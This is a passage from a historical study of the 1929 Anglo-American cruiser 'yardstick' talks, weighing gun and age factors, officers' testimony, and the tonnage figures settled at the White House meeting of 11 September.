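| Gun factor for 6-inch cruisers | Omaha, equivalent tons | British cruiser, equivalent tons | Omahas equal to one 8-inch cruiser | British cruisers equal to one 8-inch cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5,217 | 2,604 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.96 (Jones) | 5,008 | 2,500 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
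| 0.80 | 4,174 | 2,083 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.60 | 3,130 | 1,562 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.40 | 2,087 | 1,042 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

For every 100,000 tons of new 6-inch cruisers in a fleet, changing the gun factor by 0.10 changes the total by 10,000 equivalent tons, or one complete treaty cruiser. Experts could easily have disagreed by that much, since the factor depended on the range at which they expected ships to fight.

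MacDonald appears to have disagreed with Jones by much more. According to Fanning, he believed that one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones, and he told Dawes that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". The gun factor this implies depends on which small cruisers he meant. If he meant old ships of 4,200 tons, he and Jones did not really disagree, because Jones's formula gives 3.5 of them to one 8-inch cruiser. But the small cruisers in the last British proposal at Geneva averaged about 5,300 tons. For new ships of that size, MacDonald's range implies a gun factor between 0.42 and 0.75.

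Under Jones's factor, 100,000 tons of such ships would count as 96,000 tons, compared with anywhere from 42,000 to 75,000 under MacDonald's. MacDonald's estimate was rough, and each man had a motive for his figure. Neither could cite a battle between the two types that would settle the question.

The age factor was just as open to argument. If the Board had kept its curve but agreed with Jones that a twenty-year-old cruiser retained 60 per cent of its value, K would have been 1,215 instead of 972, and the British cruiser would have counted as 2,672 tons instead of 2,290. That difference of 382 tons is more than three times the effect of Jones's whole gun discount on this ship.

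The date of the comparison also affected the result. In 1929 the same British cruiser was twelve years old, and the Board's formula would have given it 3,379 equivalent tons. By 1936 that figure would have fallen by about a third, to 2,290. Under Jones's formula it would have fallen from 3,064 to 2,500. Choosing 1936 therefore lowered the value of the older British ships under both formulas, but more under the Board's.

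A cruiser's counted value fell most sharply at the age limit. The calculations in Stimson's State Department telegram of late July assumed that navies would scrap their cruisers at twenty years, so a cruiser counted for 50 or 60 per cent of its tonnage at the limit and nothing afterwards. For a fleet with many ships of nearly the same age, changing the limit by one year could affect the total more than changing the formula.

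### British weights and press yardsticks

According to Price, the plan that Dawes took to London called for Britain and Japan to draw up their own yardsticks. But only the Americans seem to have written down a formula. Hall's account of that summer, which draws on the Admiralty and Foreign Office papers, mentions no Admiralty formula. Hall also finds that the British and Americans never consulted a Japanese formula, and he suspects that the request to Japan was mainly meant to make its government feel included.

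In a July letter printed by the U.S. State Department, MacDonald complained that he could do little without the yardstick, which also makes it unlikely that the British had a finished formula. The Admiralty may well have made private calculations, but any it made had no visible effect on the talks.

Braisted found that Jones and the General Board applied their formulas to each new proposal but kept the weights from the British. In August MacDonald tried to work backwards from the result. Stimson had suggested that 300,000 tons of American cruisers could balance 330,000 tons of British ones, so the formula had to make the average American ton worth about a tenth more than the average British ton. MacDonald thought this far too little for a fleet with eight more 8-inch cruisers than his own, and he asked to see the formula. His complaint makes sense given Jones's figures, since anyone who believed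 that a large cruiser was worth several small ones would have expected the guns to count for much more than 4 per cent.

The Admiralty had its own rules for age, though it had drawn them up for other purposes. In March 1924 a member of Parliament asked how many cruisers under fifteen years old each of the main navies would have in 1929. According to Hansard (1924), the Admiralty's spokesman replied that experience had proved that one year of war service equalled two years of peace service for a light cruiser. On this basis he counted 28 light cruisers under the age limit for the British Empire, 19 already built for Japan and 10 for the United States.

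Neither American formula had a term for war service, which favoured ships that had fought. A British cruiser completed in the spring of 1917 had been through about a year and a half of war. The Admiralty's rule would raise its effective age in 1936 from nineteen to about twenty and a half. Under Jones's formula, the extra year and a half would reduce the ship's value by only another 3 per cent of the original if there were no age limit, but a twenty-year limit would exclude the ship altogether.

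The British had also raised the assumed life of a cruiser from fifteen years to twenty in 1925. Hansard (1927) records that Bridgeman, the Admiralty's minister, called this "a measure of economy" adopted in the hope that most of the ships would last that long. So the twenty-year life that Jones and Stimson used had a British precedent, but the British had adopted it to save money, not because they had found that older cruisers could still fight.

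Meanwhile, newspapers were describing other kinds of yardstick. A cable from New York in the Taranaki Daily News' *Reduction of Sea Power* (1929) reported a meeting on 14 August between Hoover, Stimson, Adams and members of the General Board. It predicted that the Americans would reconcile the two sides by giving cruisers used mainly for policing the seas a "low valuation" compared with those effective in offensive warfare.

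This would have weighted a ship by its duties, which an inspector could not measure. MacDonald had made a similar argument to Dawes and Gibson a week earlier, saying that cruisers on police work in the colonies were only partly fighting ships. The cable gave no numbers, and a low valuation for small cruisers was the opposite of what Jones had recommended. The reporter may have learned of a real change of mind at the White House, or he may only have heard what the British hoped for.

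By the winter, journalists were using "yardstick" for almost any comparison of navies. The Post's *The American Fleet*, published in New Zealand in January 1930, reported what the London *Daily Telegraph* called the results of a "yardstick" investigation. The results were separate counts of guns, torpedo tubes, aircraft and men, with no weights to combine them into a single figure. The *Telegraph* used them to argue that the American navy was already much stronger than the British in everything except small cruisers.

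One of its comparisons did use a simple weighting, taken from the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. The journal put the numbers of destroyers in the American, British and Japanese navies in the ratio 10 : 7 : 3. American destroyers generally had twelve torpedo tubes and the others six, so the journal halved the British and Japanese figures and gave the ratio in torpedo power as 10 : 3.5 : 1.5. This is the same kind of calculation as Jones's, with tubes per ship as the only factor, and it doubled the American advantage.

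## Could any formula measure a cruiser's fighting value?

Anyone could use one of the American formulas to calculate a figure for any cruiser in a few minutes, but naval officers disagreed about whether the figure meant anything. Some of their objections applied to any formula, whatever its weights. Others concerned only the particular weights chosen, and more evidence or a different bargain could have resolved them. The officers seldom distinguished between the two kinds of objection.

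### The General Board's case for plain tonnage

The Board made its broadest objection in July 1929, when it rejected Stimson's plan for comparing cruisers with destroyers. According to Price, the Board called the comparison "unsound in principle" because nobody could measure a nation's naval strength "solely by a summation of the strength of the various types of ships". Each type had its own tasks, which the Board thought would be difficult to put into a formula. Hall adds that the Board considered any such calculation dangerously arbitrary because it could not allow for the conditions that might arise in a war.

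Officials' comparisons of different ship types suggest that the Board had a point. Later in 1929, David Ingalls, the Navy's assistant secretary for aeronautics, told Stimson that one aircraft carrier was "the match for five cruisers". The Board's members, whom Stimson also interviewed, saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. Ingalls and the Board disagreed about how navies would fight the next war, and arithmetic could not resolve that disagreement.

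The objection is weaker against a formula that only compares cruisers with other cruisers, but it still applies. The Board gave cruisers the jobs of working with the battle fleet, scouting for it and protecting trade. Their value also depended on how an admiral used them. A November 1930 article from the U.S. Naval Institute cites the naval historian Alfred Mahan's view that "vessels grouped do more effective work than the same number scattered". If he was right, adding up the individual values of ten cruisers would not give their combined value, which depended partly on how they were grouped.

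But plain tonnage, which the Board preferred, is also a weighted sum. It gives every ton a weight of 1, whatever the ship's age or guns, and that is as much a choice as Jones's 0.96. Rear Admiral J. V. Chase, a member of the Board, offered a better defence of tonnage at Senate committee hearings on the London treaty in May 1930. According to the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of the testimony, he said that fighting strength was "not susceptible of exact computation" and that the only fair course was to give each country the same tonnage and let it build what it needed, within limits on the size of ships and guns. This answers the charge that a weight of 1 is arbitrary, because tonnage becomes an allowance and nobody has to claim that it measures strength. It does not answer the British complaint at Geneva that free choice would push every navy into building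 the largest ship allowed.

Tonnage was also less certain than the Board implied. Braisted writes that the Americans were shocked in 1927 when the British disclosed that they had measured their battleships in "legend" tons, an older unit, instead of standard tons. The true British total was about 604,000 tons, which put the ratio between the two battle fleets closer to 6:5 than to the equality the Americans had intended.

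The Board also objected, correctly, that the weights for age and guns were subjective and that every further factor would bring more disagreement. The twenty-year life that the Americans assumed for cruisers, for example, had begun in Britain as a way to save money. A factor for armour or speed would have needed its own unit and its own weight, and the two navies could have disagreed about both. Still, leaving out a quality is also a decision about its weight, because the formula then treats all ships as equal in that respect.

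The Board was sometimes willing to estimate fighting value. Before the London conference, it argued that the United States should be allowed two new battleships to match the British *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Price reports that it illustrated the disparity with an imagined battle in which *Nelson*, *Rodney* and two older British battleships met four of the latest American ones. In this battle, *Nelson* and *Rodney* would sink all four American ships while the older pair kept them occupied. So the Board was probably less opposed to such estimates in general than to putting them in a treaty, where other governments would have a say in them.

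### Were armour, speed and range already in the tonnage?

In his State Department telegram of 11 July, Stimson had argued that a rough formula would do, and that armour and speed depended on the factors already counted. The first point is reasonable, since two friendly governments could accept a rough formula as long as its errors did not all favour one side. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) went further, calling the parity that the two governments had reached by October a fiction, but a harmless one if countries honoured their recent pact renouncing war.

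Stimson's second point is partly right. A designer limited to 10,000 tons has to divide them among guns, armour, engines and the hull. In January 1931, a cable in the United Press Association's *Britain's New Cruisers* quoted a British expert who defended the thinly protected cruisers *Australia* and *Canberra* by saying, "You must sacrifice either speed or armour." If a ton added the same fighting value wherever the designer put it, displacement would account for every quality of the ship.

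If displacement already accounts for armour and speed, it also accounts for guns, because guns and turrets are heavy. Applied consistently, Stimson's argument leads to the General Board's formula, which counted only displacement and age. He could justify a separate gun factor only by accepting that some uses of tonnage add more fighting value than others, and then armour and speed might deserve factors too.

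The American 8-inch cruisers provide a test, because ships of the same tonnage and calibre differed greatly in armour. Rear Admiral H. E. Yarnell, chief of the Navy's Bureau of Engineering, told the senators that the first eight had practically none. Ships with 6-inch guns could defeat them in a close action, and he thought the 6-inch gun was as effective as the 8-inch against an unarmoured ship at ranges up to 18,000 yards. The Navy planned to put more armour on later ships. Rear Admiral George Day of the General Board said that one of these would be safe from 6-inch shells beyond 12,000 yards.

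Together, the two estimates imply that better armour would cut about 6,000 yards from the range at which a 6-inch cruiser was dangerous. Neither American formula would have reflected this. Suppose the Navy completed two 10,000-ton ships, an unarmoured one in 1930 and an armoured one in 1934. In 1936, Jones's formula would value them at 8,800 and 9,600 equivalent tons, a difference due entirely to age.

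Speed is harder to weigh because its value does not rise smoothly. A 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article gave the speed of the American 8-inch cruisers as 32.5 knots and that of the 6-inch cruisers as 33, and criticized the larger type as unable to run down the ships it was supposed to hunt. One more knot would have allowed it to catch them, while a second might have added little. The value of a ship's speed also depends on the ships it sails with. Rear Admiral William Standley, the assistant chief of naval operations, told the senators that a fleet moves at the speed of its slowest member and that the faster fleet can decide whether to fight. One slow ship can therefore reduce the value of all the others, and a formula that values ships separately and adds up the results does not account for this.

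Stimson did not mention range, the quality American officers wanted most. Tonnage accounted for range only indirectly, through hull size, and range mattered much more to a navy with few bases than to one with many.

Better weights could not solve this problem, because a fair formula would have to weight range differently for American and British ships, and it would then no longer be a common measure. Chase told the senators that even identical ships would not serve two countries equally well, because they would operate under different conditions.

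### What was a 6-inch gun worth?

Gun power looked easier to calculate. Rear Admiral William Leahy, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, told the senators that a 6-inch shell weighed 105 pounds and an 8-inch shell 260. The table below combines those weights with the rates of fire that three officers gave. The last column compares the weight of shell one 6-inch gun could fire with what one 8-inch gun could fire in the same time. The first row uses figures that Price attributes to Admiral William Pratt, commander of the United States Fleet and Stimson's chief naval adviser in London.

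| Source of the estimate | 8-inch gun, shots per minute | 6-inch gun, shots per minute | 6-inch output as a share of 8-inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt | 3 | 9 | 1.21 |
| Leahy, 6-inch guns in open mounts | 4 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Leahy, 6-inch guns in turrets | 4 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Robison, at 12,000 yards | about equal | about equal | 0.40 |
| Robison, at 12,000 yards, counting only hits | about equal | about equal | 0.23 |

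Rear Admiral Samuel Robison, the superintendent of the Naval Academy, explained that the smaller gun lost its advantage in rate of fire at long range because gunners had to see where one shot fell before they could correct the next. If a shell took 20 seconds to arrive, they could fire only three times a minute, however fast they could load. He also estimated that the chances of a hit at 12,000 yards were about 7 to 4 in favour of the 8-inch gun.

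Jones's gun factor of 0.96 lies within this very wide spread. As a rough illustration, suppose the top figure held in every close action and the bottom one in every distant action. Jones's factor would then suit a navy that expected to fight about three quarters of its actions at close range. Robison thought 5 per cent a liberal allowance for fighting in fog. If those were the only close actions, the factor would fall to 0.28.

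The calculation is crude, because it compares single guns and ignores armour. A ship could also carry more of the smaller guns. Yarnell thought a 10,000-ton cruiser could probably have twelve 6-inch guns, while the new 8-inch cruisers were to have nine guns. Allowing for that would raise every figure in the last column by a third.

The witnesses agreed about much of the gunnery. Pratt agreed that an 8-inch cruiser would win at long range. Leahy preferred the 8-inch type, but accepted that a 6-inch cruiser would have a good chance if poor visibility let it come within 10,000 yards. They differed over which conditions to plan for. Pratt called the 8-inch gun a "corker" in clear weather, but said nobody could count on clear weather. The gun factor therefore depended partly on predicting where and when the next war's battles would happen.

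According to the U.S. Senate abstract, nineteen officers favoured the 8-inch cruiser and only four the 6-inch. This is weaker evidence for a low gun factor than it seems, because the officers were judging which type was worth more to the United States, which had few bases. Most of the nineteen also opposed a treaty that limited the 8-inch type.

The value of a gun also depended on what the other side had. Standley thought that a 6-inch cruiser had an even chance against another, but an 8-inch cruiser would sink it or drive it back to the fleet. Rear Admiral J. M. Reeves, also of the General Board, pointed out that if the United States built only 6-inch cruisers, every merchant ship with 6-inch guns would become more valuable. A treaty that changed the mix of ships would therefore change the weights on which it was based.

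This is a problem for any permanent formula. Comparing the two fleets as they would stand on a fixed date, 1936, partly addressed it, because the negotiators had a rough idea of which ships each side would have by then.

Other faults were easier to repair. Negotiators could have added the number of guns on a ship, which both American formulas left out. Jones's included only the guns' calibre. The ten American Omahas had twelve 6-inch guns each, and the London *Daily Telegraph*, quoted in The Post in January 1930, said that the British had no 6-inch cruiser to compare with them. Yet under Jones's formula, a ton of Omaha counted for no more than a ton of any other 6-inch cruiser of the same age.

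### Was the 8-inch cruiser a good standard?

On 28 January 1930 Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor on the American staff in London, told the delegation that the standard ship, the 8-inch cruiser, was "an artificial type" that violated "all tenets of good design". According to Braisted, he complained that the General Board had demanded so much speed and such heavy guns that the designers had to sacrifice protection.

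He was arguing about what the United States should build, but his criticism also affected the formula. If the standard ship was a poor design, a good 6-inch cruiser of the same tonnage might deserve a gun factor above 1. Yarnell and Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn, chief of staff of the United States Fleet, told the senators that a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns could be at least as good as one with 8-inch guns. Seven other officers disagreed. The navy was therefore divided over which type to discount and by how much.

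Some British officers came to share Van Keuren's opinion. In March 1931 the *Daily Telegraph*, quoted in the United Press Association's *Royal Navy Cruisers*, called Britain's own 10,000-ton ships a "hybrid type born of political expediency". It said the highest naval authorities condemned them for repeating the defects of the early battlecruisers, three of which blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The expert who defended *Australia* and *Canberra* replied that they were meant to protect trade routes, where speed mattered most. Both sides could be right, since the thin armour that would doom a ship in a fleet battle might matter much less on patrol.

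Experience at sea could have settled some of these objections to the weights, but the Americans had no such experience in the summer of 1929. The Navy commissioned *Salt Lake City*, its first 8-inch cruiser of the new type, that December, months after Jones and the Board had submitted their formulas.

### Bases and merchant ships

In October 1929 Captain Dudley Knox, an American naval officer and historian, presented the argument to general readers in *Naval Reduction and Parity*, published in Scientific American. He discussed the yardstick, the earlier talks on naval limits and how those talks affected the American position. The General Board resented the talks because of the 1922 ban on new Pacific bases.

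The lack of bases was central to the American case that equal fleets would not bring equal sea power. A few hours after Van Keuren's attack, Jones told the delegation that the United States could not match Britain's sea power because Britain led in bases and merchant ships. Rear Admiral M. M. Taylor, the Navy's director of war plans, told the senators that sea power consisted of the navy, the merchant fleet and the bases, so limiting one of the three could not produce parity in sea power. Ten of the witnesses thought that a fair definition of parity had to include more than the fighting strength of the two fleets.

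Distance from a base could cancel a large advantage in ships. Jones told the senators that in the western Pacific the American lead of 5 to 3 over Japan was really 5 to 5. A formula would have struggled to include this effect. That October the Board refused to endorse a statement that British bases in the Western Hemisphere were no menace to the United States. It explained that their military value lay mainly in "their position and natural physical characteristics", and much less in how far Britain had developed them. An undeveloped harbour might therefore be valuable in a war, but a formula based on guns and tonnage would not count it.

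Adams, the Secretary of the Navy, replied that if the negotiators counted bases and merchant ships, they would also have to count fuel, population, wealth, food supplies and raw materials, and would never agree. Pratt therefore separated "fleet combat strength" from naval strength "in the broad", because he thought only the first could be measured with reasonable accuracy.

Both men were defending a treaty they had helped negotiate, but their reply is persuasive. If the Americans had asked for credit for their lack of bases, Britain could have asked for credit for its dependence on imported food. The American argument was also more a reason for the United States to have more than equality in ships, or at least to choose their type, than an objection to comparing cruisers. Jones concluded more modestly that because his country was behind in everything else, it had to be equal in naval strength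 and needed long-range ships that could survive far from home.

### Trade routes and the Admiralty's view

The British also looked beyond the fleets, to the work their cruisers had to do. When the government accepted Coolidge's invitation to Geneva in February 1927, it wrote that the size of its fleet depended on the Empire's geography, its long communications and its need to protect food supplies (Szudarek, 2014, *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*). The Foreign Office still thought this way two years later. Hall found that Robert Craigie approved of everything in Hoover's speech of 30 May 1929 except the remark that all nations agreed that "the defensive needs of navies are relative".

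The opening of the First World War supports the British case. In August 1914 Britain had about 797,000 tons of cruisers, according to the November 1930 article, and only about a quarter of that tonnage was with the main fleet. Some 42 ships in eleven squadrons patrolled the trade routes and the points where those routes met. According to the article, these duties always required enough ships to search an area and relieve one another on station, and a fighting value per ton would not show whether a navy had enough. Numbers alone were not sufficient either, so the Admiralty also sent old battleships to support several of the scattered squadrons in case a powerful enemy ship broke out.

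But the number of cruisers that Britain said it needed had fallen. In January 1930 a naval writer for the *Daily Telegraph* reported, in a cable that appears in the United Press Association's *Britain's Navy*, that the Admiralty had decided on a minimum of 80 in 1923–24, that the Cabinet had cut this to 72, and that 50 would now be enough. A. V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Commons in May 1930 that his naval advisers had accepted 50 only for the period up to 1936 (Hansard, 1930). So the supposedly absolute need also depended on a forecast of how long peace would last.

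There is little sign that the Admiralty objected to the American weights, which the Americans did not disclose. *Sea Power*, a May 1929 report by the Australian and N.Z. Press Association, describes British experts as studying the formula closely. It records that British naval opinion considered a total of 250,000 tons of cruisers "utterly insufficient", however the ships were weighted. Jones recalled that at Geneva the British had called the 8-inch cruiser essentially an offensive weapon and the smaller cruiser a defensive one. If the two types had different purposes, it made more sense to limit them separately than to work out how many tons of one equalled a ton of the other.

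The two navies were preparing for different wars. According to Price, Admiral W. W. Fisher, the deputy chief of the British naval staff, circulated a summary of Admiralty policy in May 1929, under which the navy had to secure British territory and "freedom of sea passage to and from all parts of the empire". Fisher did not think war with the United States was possible, and he based his preparations on a war in the Far East. A month later, Hoover asked Jones to judge how many American cruisers would equal the British force, bearing in mind "a possible conflict of the two fleets". Even if Jones had found the perfect answer, the Admiralty would not have known whether it had enough cruisers for the war it was planning for.

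## What happened when the formula was applied to the two fleets?

In the summer of 1929, Jones and the General Board tested each new proposal against their formulas, but the two governments bargained in ships and unweighted tons. The best-recorded use of a formula came on 11 September, when Hoover had the Board's secretary do the calculations at the White House.

### The Americans keep their weights to themselves

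On 18 July MacDonald wrote that little could be done without a formula. He had good reason to expect one, because a week earlier Stimson had offered, in a State Department telegram, to send a naval expert "at once", or to exchange views on the weights, if London would first accept his principles.

MacDonald's letter, which Dawes cabled to Washington, also corrected the American count of British 8-inch cruisers. An American note had listed fourteen, and apparently ten more under construction or planned. MacDonald thought these numbers came from an outdated white paper. Britain had fifteen built or under construction and three projected, and he had slowed down two of those three. The Americans had counted six ships too many, or about 60,000 tons. Jones's gun factor would have cut the combined tonnage of Britain's 6-inch cruisers by less than 10,000 tons, so a mistake in the list of ships could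 matter much more than the choice of gun factor.

Stimson still sent no weights. In a State Department telegram written a few days before Dawes and Gibson met MacDonald on 29 July, he held back "a definitive series of figures" until the principles were settled. The Americans had made "some rough calculations", which assumed that Britain would stop work on three new 8-inch cruisers and two projected 6-inch ones. Stimson hoped for a "theoretical tonnage" of 200,000 to 250,000 tons in 1936. In another telegram that week, he told Dawes that MacDonald had to understand the need for a "practical cessation until 1936" of further British cruiser building.

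It is not clear what Stimson meant by "theoretical". Price takes the 250,000 as ordinary tons, which would have required the Americans to give up about five of the twenty-three 8-inch cruisers in their programme. But Stimson had allowed for age and guns, so he may have meant equivalent tons. If the 8-inch ships averaged three years old in 1936, Jones's formula would put the whole American programme at a little under 270,000 equivalent tons, and giving up two of those ships would have brought it almost down to 250,000. MacDonald could not have known which Stimson meant without seeing the weights.

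Fanning writes that Hoover and Stimson were backing away from the yardstick because they feared that a technical argument would distract the public and draw other countries into talks of their own. This may explain why they said so little about it to London. But they had not given it up, since Hoover insisted on using it in September.

### Sixty British cruisers, then fifty

On 29 July MacDonald gave Dawes and Gibson his first figures. Britain would have sixty cruisers totalling nearly 376,000 tons, fifteen with 8-inch guns and forty-five with 6-inch. The United States would have eighteen 8-inch cruisers and twenty 6-inch. Price puts the difference between the fleets at twenty-two ships but only 30,000 tons. For that to be right, the ten 6-inch cruisers the Americans needed to build, in addition to their ten Omahas, would have had to average about 9,500 tons each.

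Either way, the Americans would have had to build many more cruisers to reach parity. MacDonald acknowledged that most of the American fleet was "in a program" while most of the British fleet was already "on water". The American senator William Borah made a similar complaint three days later. A press report, *Naval Limitations*, quotes him as saying that Britain had 59 modern cruisers, with eight more to come, and that parity combined only with limitation "means very little".

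MacDonald compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who serve each other dinner in dishes from which only the host can eat. Fanning takes this as a sign that MacDonald no longer thought a yardstick would make much difference. Stimson disliked the British figures and suspected that the Admiralty had won the prime minister over.

Gibson thought Stimson was being too harsh. In a letter that Dawes cabled to Washington in early August, Gibson described MacDonald as a novice who depended on the Admiralty for his numbers but was almost as open to American guidance. The figures were tentative, and MacDonald had offered them only to start "the ball rolling". Gibson also thought they were a real advance on 1927, when the British had insisted on completing their whole building programme. Now they were considering giving up all new construction, although they had not yet agreed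 to stop replacing small cruisers.

Gibson suggested four ways to close the gap:

1. Britain could scrap some of the new ships already under construction.
2. Britain could agree not to replace small cruisers that became obsolete between 1931 and 1936.
3. Britain could replace its obsolete small cruisers with ships carrying 4.7-inch or 5-inch guns, and count them as destroyers.
4. Britain could let the United States have considerably more 8-inch cruisers.

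The third idea, moving small cruisers into another category, would have reduced the cruiser total without necessarily reducing the number of ships at sea. The Admiralty wanted these ships partly for police work in distant waters, which required more comfort and endurance than a destroyer offered but not 6-inch guns. Reclassifying them might have been sensible, but it would have improved the cruiser balance by changing what counted as a cruiser, and the ships would still have used up destroyer tonnage.

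Gibson was most hopeful about the fourth idea. MacDonald and Alexander, the Admiralty's minister, had told him that they did not care how large the American lead in 8-inch cruisers was, because they did not expect the two navies to fight. Dawes was more doubtful. According to his telegram, when he suggested at the same meeting that the British proposal should allow the United States "18 or more" large cruisers and Britain "45 or less" small ones, Alexander objected immediately, with MacDonald's encouragement. Dawes expected MacDonald to retreat from his more generous remarks, and he was largely right, since in September the British were still holding to eighteen large cruisers for the United States.

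None of these men was comfortable with the numbers. Dawes called himself "technically ignorant". MacDonald complimented the Americans on their insight when Dawes read him a sentence from Washington saying there was no evidence that the prime minister understood the figures.

On 8 August MacDonald reduced the British requirement from sixty cruisers to fifty. Price attributes this to the American rejection of MacDonald's first figures and to further consultation with the Admiralty. The Admiralty's official explanation was the recent Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which governments had renounced war. In either case, the British government made the largest concession of the summer without having seen the formula.

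MacDonald's concession cut the number of British cruisers by 17 per cent, from sixty to fifty, but reduced their total tonnage by only 10 per cent, from about 376,000 tons to the 339,000 he proposed in September. If the other fifty ships stayed the same, the ten he gave up averaged about 3,700 tons. They were probably among the smallest and oldest in the fleet, and many ships of that kind would have been close to the twenty-year limit by 1936 anyway.

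In a report of 24 August, the General Board called the new proposal "somewhat vague and incomplete" and said that it heavily favoured Britain. The Board wanted all twenty-three 8-inch cruisers that Congress had authorised, against Britain's fifteen. Stimson passed on that figure and wrote that if the fifty British cruisers came to 330,000 tons, "we could go into a conference". MacDonald replied that 330,000 was too low, suggested 339,000, and would accept only eighteen American 8-inch cruisers, mainly because of Japan.

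| Date, 1929 | Proposal from | British cruisers | British tons | American 8-inch cruisers | American tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Stimson | not stated | 200,000–250,000 ("theoretical") | not stated | 200,000–250,000 ("theoretical") |
| 29 July | MacDonald | 60, including 15 8-inch | about 376,000 | 18 | about 346,000, from Price's figures |
| 8 August | MacDonald | 50 | not stated | more than Britain | not stated |
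| Late August | Stimson | 50, including 15 8-inch | 330,000 | 23 | 300,000 |
| Early September | MacDonald | 50, including 15 8-inch | 339,000 | 18 | unclear |
| 11 September | Stimson, after the White House meeting | 50, including 15 8-inch | 339,000 | 21 | 315,500 |

The last American figure for early September is unclear because the sources conflict. Braisted writes that MacDonald would have required the Americans to build 85,500 tons of new 6-inch cruisers. With eighteen 8-inch ships and the ten Omahas, this comes to 336,000 tons. The 85,500 may be a slip for 88,500, which would bring the American total to exactly 339,000, the same as the British. But *The Negotiations*, an Auckland Star report of 10 September 1929, mentions hints in London that Britain's offer would leave the United States with only 295,000 to 305,000 tons. On those figures, the British still expected an American ton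 to count for more than one of their own.

### The White House meeting of 11 September

Hoover was dissatisfied with the progress of the talks and called the General Board to the White House on 11 September. Stimson, Adams and Jones were also there. Admiral Charles F. Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations, led the Board. According to Price, the only record of the meeting is a memorandum by the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, so the account comes from the Board's side.

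Ghormley began by reading the Board's latest report, in which the Board accepted the British figure of 339,000 tons as the standard for parity. In return, the Board wanted twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, two fewer than in August, along with the ten Omahas and some new 6-inch cruisers. It also repeated its advice against using a yardstick.

Hoover pointed out that the Board had not used the yardstick to reach its American figures. Jones explained that the Board believed MacDonald had abandoned it. Hoover replied that MacDonald had not, and that the yardstick was necessary.

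The Board's belief makes sense if MacDonald had offered the Americans 339,000 tons. The two fleets would then have had equal tonnage without any discount for age or guns, so the offer would look like a return to the old method. The Board then only had to exchange 30,000 tons of 6-inch cruisers for three more 8-inch ships. But if the British still expected the smaller American total given in the *Auckland Star*, the Board had misread them.

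Hoover asked Ghormley to use the formula based on displacement and age to work out how many cruisers the U.S. Navy would need to match Britain's fifty. Ghormley's answer was twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new 6-inch cruisers. Hoover then asked him to include the gun factor, which only changed the five new 6-inch cruisers to four and a half.

Hoover next asked whether twenty-one, ten and four were the correct figures for parity under the yardstick, and the officers confirmed that they were. He had evidently rounded the half-ship down. At about a quarter past twelve, Hughes told him that the Board had "completed its last study of the cruiser question", and left.

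That afternoon, Adams brought the Board a dispatch that Stimson had drafted for London. The dispatch said that the Board accepted "as representing parity" a fleet of twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, ten Omahas and four new 6-inch cruisers of 7,000 tons. Adams asked the members whether they had agreed to this. They said they had not, because they understood the President to have asked only whether the figures followed from the formula. Adams went back to Hoover.

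Joseph Cotton, the Under-Secretary of State, came to the Board's rooms that evening. Braisted adds that Stimson eventually came too. The Board drew up a table comparing the fleets under different conditions, this time using both age and guns. It then agreed that twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, ten Omahas and five new 6-inch cruisers would give parity. Cotton changed the telegram, and Hughes amended the Board's report and signed it.

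Hoover's account of the morning differs from the Board's. He maintained that Jones, Hughes and another admiral had confirmed that the figures represented parity, and he told Stimson that he could not see "any cause for confusion". Ghormley's memorandum partly supports both accounts. Hoover's question included the words "to give parity", so he could reasonably have taken a yes as confirming parity. But the Board had said for months that no formula could measure fighting value, and the officers could have confirmed the calculation without accepting the method. Price cannot explain why they did not make this clear at the time. They may have thought that Hoover already understood, or they may have resented their small part in the talks.

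Jones had written one of the American formulas, yet Stimson later recalled that Jones dismissed the yardstick as "camouflage" during the meeting. The word fits Jones's apparent intention in February, when he seems to have wanted the yardstick to bring two unlike fleets under one ceiling.

The Board finally settled on the same fleet that Ghormley had calculated from age and displacement, the two elements in the Board's formula. Its officers had spent a day denying that the formula's result was parity, but they then accepted a result that differed from Hoover's by one 7,000-ton ship.

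### Checking the totals

As Price describes it, the Board's report lists twenty-one 8-inch cruisers at 10,000 tons each, ten Omahas at 7,500 tons each and 58,500 tons of new 6-inch cruisers. These add up to 343,500 tons, but the report gives the total as 315,500. Price suggested that 58,500 might be a clerical error for about 30,000.

A better explanation is that the figure belongs to an earlier version of the report. With the Omahas at 7,050 tons each, the two versions come out exactly:

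| | 8-inch cruisers | Omahas | New 6-inch cruisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable version on the morning of 11 September | 210,000 | 70,500 | 58,500 | 339,000 |
| Version signed that night | 210,000 | 70,500 | 35,000 | 315,500 |

The first total matches the British figure to the ton, as we would expect if the Board had matched plain tonnage without a yardstick. The match also supports Ghormley's account, in which Hoover complained about this. In the second version, the new 6-inch tonnage is five ships of 7,000 tons each, the number the Board accepted that evening. The 58,500 tons therefore cannot be part of a fleet of 315,500 tons, but it was probably a real figure and not a slip.

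The formula cut the tonnage of new 6-inch cruisers that the Americans needed by 23,500 tons, the equivalent of more than three ships. The average American ton now counted for about 7 per cent more than the average British ton, compared with 10 per cent more in Stimson's August figures.

Stimson's afternoon dispatch has a smaller discrepancy. It gave the total as "about 315,000 tons", but four new 6-inch cruisers and the same Omahas bring the fleet to only 308,500 tons. He may have counted the Omahas as 7,500-ton ships, which would make the total 313,000 tons. Fanning also gives the settlement as four new cruisers, Hoover's figure from the morning, but the signed report had five.

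### Why the gun factor changed so little

The gun factor changed the American fleet by only half a ship. Ghormley's memorandum, as Price describes it, does not include the factor's value, but Jones's factor of 0.96 would produce about this result.

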